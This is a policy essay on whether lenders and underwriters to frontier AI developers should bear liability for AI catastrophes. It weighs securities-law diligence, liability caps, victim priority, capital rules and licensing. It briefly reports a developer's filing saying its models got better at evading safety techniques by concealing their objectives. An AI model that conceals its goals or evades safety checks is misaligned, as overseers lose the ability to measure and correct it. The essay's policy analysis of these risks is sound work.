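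The treatment of experts would be dangerous to copy for AI. If a lender could rely on any evaluator's report in the same way, it would need only a favourable report from an evaluator the developer had chosen and paid. The statute could let lenders rely on an evaluator only if they or a regulator had selected it and the lenders had read the full report, including its list of what the evaluator could not examine.

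### What the banks checked in 2026

SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI has postponed its offering, and Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns, according to Business Today. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* says OpenAI is not expected to list before 2027.

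Anthropic (2026) lists 22 banks that underwrote its offering, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They sold $93.5bn of shares under a registration statement that took effect on November 18th. Section 11 therefore gave all 22 a reason to investigate whether the company's disclosures were accurate and complete, which is different from investigating whether its models were safe.

Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that its ability to measure how well the models were aligned "may decline as a result". It also said that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misbehaviour could undermine that work. An underwriter had to check that these statements were true and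 left out nothing important, but did not have to get Anthropic to solve the problems.

Disclosing a danger can even protect the banks. The Jerusalem Post notes in a report on SpaceX's filing that risk warnings alert investors and also help to shield a company from liability. Suppose one of Anthropic's models caused a catastrophe next year and the shares became worthless. Buyers in the offering would have lost $93.5bn, but they would have no claim against the banks under section 11 if the filing had described the danger accurately. People harmed by the model would have no claim under section 11 in any case, because it protects only investors.

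Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about risks to people other than investors, and suggests that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for public risks. Outsiders could check the claims in such a prospectus. But if the developer were liable only for inaccuracies, it could truthfully describe inadequate safeguards and owe no damages.

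The investigation also covers the facts only up to a single date. If a developer changed its safeguards on November 19th, that would not make the registration statement false as of the 18th. A loan may last for years, so a defence for lenders has to depend on checks throughout that time. Section 11 did not apply to another $26bn of shares that Anthropic sold privately, without registering them, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those buyers may have investigated carefully, but section 11 did not require an underwriter to do so.

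Section 11 encourages some safety checks. If a developer wrote in its registration statement that it independently tested every model before release, its underwriters would have to verify this. A cautious lawyer might then replace the sentence with a warning that tests can fail. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic told investors it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, a statement that no test result is likely to disprove.

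### How a defence becomes paperwork

To adapt the defence, the statute would make it depend on whether the lender had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer met specific safety conditions, rather than on whether the developer had described its safety accurately. This would give lenders a strong reason to investigate, but they might care more about satisfying a court than about finding problems. Daeryun Law sensibly advises underwriters to have lawyers design and document the investigation, but lawyers will tend to favour steps that look thorough in the written record.

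The bank with the $5bn loan could commission the $5m check, which halves the risk, or spend $1m on a questionnaire that does not reduce the risk. Suppose a court would accept either as reasonable. The table shows the bank's yearly cost, including what it spends on the check or questionnaire and the liability it can expect.

| Rule | No check | $1m questionnaire | $5m check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $100m | $101m | $55m |
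| Diligence removes all liability | $100m | $1m | $5m |
| Diligence halves the cap | $100m | $51m | $30m |

With a complete defence, the questionnaire is the bank's cheapest choice, and the risk of an accident stays at 1%. If diligence only halves the cap, from twice the loan to the amount of the loan, the better check is cheapest because the bank can still lose money in an accident. The partial defence also gives the bank more reason to check than having no defence would, since the $5m check saves it $70m rather than $45m. But victims can collect only half as much from a diligent bank.

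A partial defence will still reward lenders for merely sending a questionnaire if courts accept that as an adequate assessment, so the statute should set some minimum requirements. It could require a lender to verify certain facts from original evidence, such as whether test environments are isolated, and to check them again when the developer starts using a more capable model. The lender should also lose the defence if it finds a serious problem and keeps lending without getting it fixed. Otherwise, an assessment that found serious problems would protect the lender as well as one that found none.

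Meeting the minimum should not be enough to prove reasonable care. Weil and Arnold warn that protecting AI companies from liability in return for light measures, such as transparency and outside verification, would greatly reduce their incentive to do anything else. They were writing about developers, but lenders would respond similarly. A court should also be free to find the industry's usual check inadequate. Otherwise, lenders could protect each other by all asking the same easy questions. A regulator could help by repeating a sample of checks each year and publishing what the lenders had missed.

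### Who may sue

The clause should let victims recover through one person acting for all of them, probably the trustee in the developer's bankruptcy. Thousands of separate lawsuits would use up money the victims need, and the first victims to sue might exhaust the lenders' capped liability. The trustee would establish the total damages, subtract what the developer and its insurers had paid, and bill each lender. If the developer avoided bankruptcy by settling cheaply, a court could appoint someone to do the same job.

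Letting people sue when they have not suffered harm would make the trigger for liability much less clear. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If such groups could sue lenders before an accident, the cost of lending would depend on how many lawsuits activists could afford. But somebody has to act when a lender skips its checks and no accident follows, so a state attorney general could seek a fixed penalty in those cases.

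The statute should also prevent companies from removing these rights by contract. SpaceX's offering documents contain provisions that discourage shareholders from suing, according to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026). A developer's customers may sign documents with similar provisions, though bystanders do not. Weil and Arnold would let developers and users allocate losses between themselves by contract, as long as this did not affect third parties.

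### A $300bn accident

Suppose a developer has $120bn of assets, $10bn of insurance and $5bn of loans from each of two banks. One of its models causes a $300bn accident.

| Source | Payment to victims |
|---|---|
| Developer's assets | $120bn |
| Insurance | $10bn |
| Lenders, at twice their loans | $20bn |
| Unpaid | $150bn |

The clause raises the victims' recovery from 43% of their losses to 50%, but only if they can claim all the developer's assets before the banks do. If the loans were secured, the banks would first take back their $10bn, and $160bn would stay unpaid.

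The clause does more to encourage diligence. If the accident had a 1% chance each year, halving that chance would save each bank $50m a year, so each could afford a thorough check. The banks would still have little influence over expensive precautions. Halving the risk would save the developer $600m a year, its insurer $50m and the two banks $100m in total, while society would save $1.5bn. The companies would therefore reject a precaution that cost $1bn a year, because together they would save only $750m.

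If the accident cost only $100bn, the banks would owe nothing. The clause therefore most affects developers with moderate assets and large loans.

### Rearranging the developer's finances

Developers and lenders would look for ways around the clause. Che and Spier begin with New York's taxi industry, where accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. Owners had borrowed heavily against their medallions, the licences needed to run a cab, worth about $275,000 each. They also split large fleets into companies with two or three medallions each. A man permanently disabled by a taxi won $3.2m from a jury but settled for $132,000 because he could not collect the rest.

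In their numerical example, an owner needs $300 for a medallion that will keep its value and help earn $200. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. The owner can cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% with effort equivalent to spending $18. This is worthwhile to the owner only if an accident would cost them more than $180. The lender can't see whether the owner makes the effort.

| Arrangement | Repayment, if the owner takes care | What the owner loses in an accident | Does the owner take care? |
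|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loan of $300 | $300 | $200 | Yes |
| Secured loan of $500, with $200 taken out of the business | $500 | Nothing | No |
| Victims paid before the lender | $333 | $167 | No |
| Lender liable for all the harm | $400 | $100 | No |
| Only the first $300 of debt ranks ahead of victims | $300 | $200 | Yes |

Without regulation, the owner would choose the $500 loan, which leaves nothing for victims. Lender liability removes the reason to borrow that much, because a lender that has to pay victims will charge for the extra risk. But the higher repayment leaves the owner with less to lose, as in Pitchford's model. Che and Spier conclude that lender liability does more good than harm when owners could otherwise easily move money out of victims' reach.

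Liability works better if the lender can accurately observe how much care the owner takes. It then leads them to choose the right precautions and limit the loan to what the business needs. Without liability, better monitoring may make things worse, because it helps the lender and the owner pursue their joint interest at the victims' expense.

A developer can most easily avoid a rule that covers only lenders by selling shares instead of borrowing. Anthropic received about $91.6bn from its public offering and $26bn from the private sale, compared with a $15bn credit line from banks. If it had drawn the whole line, the clause would have made those banks liable for up to $30bn. Selling $15bn of extra shares instead would have removed this liability. Replacing debt with equity has some benefit, because shareholders then bear more of the loss from an accident and have more reason to want the developer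 to be careful, but it removes the outside lender. A statute could apply the same clause to anyone who provides more than, say, $1bn, whether as a loan or in return for shares. Its drafters would then have to deal with the problems of collecting from shareholders.

Che and Spier point out that a company can protect a factory from accident victims' claims by selling it to a separate company and leasing it back. Anthropic's chip leases have a similar effect, whatever the reasons for choosing them, since victims could not claim chips that Anthropic does not own. To include these deals, the clause should cover any loan whose repayment depends mainly on a frontier developer's payments, as well as guarantors such as Broadcom.

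It is hard to predict how far companies would go to avoid liability. Che and Spier cite a study that attributed a 20% increase in the number of small American companies between 1967 and 1980 to large companies outsourcing dangerous work. But another study found that oil companies brought more of the work in-house when liability for spills increased, perhaps because they needed to take more care. A frontier developer could hardly outsource the training of its main model, but it could move its data centres, chips or most dangerous tests into separate companies.

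A country's courts may be unable to reach foreign lenders. The statute could therefore forbid developers to take a large loan from any lender that has not accepted the courts' jurisdiction and shown that it could pay up to the cap. Banks might well accept these terms, since 12 of the 22 that underwrote Anthropic's shares belong to foreign groups, and all 12 took on American liability under section 11 to earn their fees. A private fund with few assets would be a greater problem, so a lender's proof that it could pay would matter more than where it was based.

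### Small developers and open models

The clause could make credit scarce for small developers. A $50m loan would carry liability of up to $100m, which is an expected loss of up to $1m a year if the annual risk is 1%. A check that halved the risk would save the lender at most $0.5m a year, so the lender would not spend $5m on it. It would instead add two percentage points to the interest rate or refuse the loan. The lender would break even on a $5m check at a loan of $500m, so applying the clause to smaller loans would make them more expensive without leading to any checks.

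A threshold of $500m would solve most of this problem, as long as the statute added together all of a developer's loans. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the clause by borrowing $5bn in 11 loans of under $500m each. The threshold would leave out a small developer with a dangerous model, so a regulator would have to supervise such a developer directly.

Even with a threshold, the clause would favour rich developers. A company with plenty of cash could stop borrowing, while a challenger that relied on debt would have to pay more to borrow. This may be justified if the challenger could not pay for an accident, just as bond requirements probably improved matters in Texas when they drove some oil producers out of business. But the rich developer may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the clause would not affect it.

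A sudden withdrawal of credit after a minor incident could also lead a developer to cut safety spending first. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned that slow growth could increase its risk of default under its financing agreements, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use. The clause should therefore let a lender keep lending for a limited time, without losing its reduced cap, while the developer fixes a problem.

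The rule needs separate terms for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can withdraw these models once they are published, so a lender might face claims years after the developer repaid the loan. Exempting these models would encourage developers to publish weights to protect their lenders. But unlimited liability for later misuse might make lenders refuse to finance any open model, including harmless ones that researchers and small companies use.

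A compromise would make lenders liable for harm from an open model for a fixed period after publication, perhaps five years, if their loans were outstanding on the publication date. Those lenders would then want a thorough check before publication, including tests of what the model could do with its safeguards removed. They would not be liable for dangers that later users created by adding new abilities. Victims would still have to prove which model an attacker had used, so the statute would probably cover only some of the harm.

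### Rules that need no extended liability

A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. If the developer in the $300bn example had to hold $300bn rather than $120bn, halving the 1% risk would save it $1.5bn a year, the full benefit to society. No lender would need to understand AI safety. But the taxi owners' behaviour suggests that the law would also have to restrict dividends, share buybacks and secured borrowing, so that the money remained available to compensate victims.

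Few companies could meet such a requirement. Anthropic would have been about $50bn short even if it had kept all the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June and added the proceeds of its November share sales. Che and Spier note Shavell's warning that minimum asset requirements can keep efficient companies out of a market. A lower requirement would be more practical, but it would leave much of the harm from a catastrophe uncovered and give no outsider a new reason to check the developer.

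Paying accident victims before secured lenders would provide such a reason. The bank with a secured $5bn loan would normally expect to recover it after an accident. If victims were paid first, a 1% annual chance of losing the whole loan would cost the bank $50m a year on average. Halving that chance would save it $25m, five times the price of the check. The bank could not lose more than it had lent, so this rule should frighten lenders less than the draft clause. In the $300bn accident, victims would receive the $10bn that would otherwise go to secured lenders.

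Che and Spier find that when lenders can't observe a company's care, giving victims priority works at least as well as lender liability. Their preferred rule, which works better still, lets a company give lenders first claim on its assets up to a limit, while any further debt ranks behind victims' claims. The limit should match what the business needs to borrow, and Che and Spier compare setting it to the way American regulators decide how much a utility should have spent on equipment. Regulators could easily get the limit wrong for a developer that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

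The right choice therefore depends on how well lenders can check whether a developer is careful. If they can't, protecting some of their loans keeps interest rates low and leaves the owner with more to lose. If they can, ranking all their loans below victims' claims gives them more reason to check. Neither version would affect a developer without debt, or chips owned by a leasing company.

Direct licensing would apply to every frontier developer, including those with plenty of cash and their own data centres. An official could refuse permission for a dangerous training run or release without waiting for an accident or proving who had caused it. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that delaying a model for more safety tests could harm its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A developer may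 find that problem hard to solve alone, but if every developer had to pass the same tests, a careful one would lose less by waiting.

Weil and Arnold object that approval rules require officials to identify the right precautions early, while experts still disagree about the risks. Liability leaves that choice to companies, which know more about their models, and courts rule after an accident, when more facts are available. The objection is strongest for precautions that nobody has invented yet and weaker for those that officials can already specify and inspect, such as isolating a test environment from the internet. Courts also get this better information too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

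A country that licensed developers could also keep the clause for lenders, but it would have to decide how a developer's licence affected lenders' liability. If a licence counted as proof of due diligence, lenders would ask to see it and check nothing else. If it counted only as evidence of due diligence, they would still have a reason to look for dangers that the licensing officials had missed.
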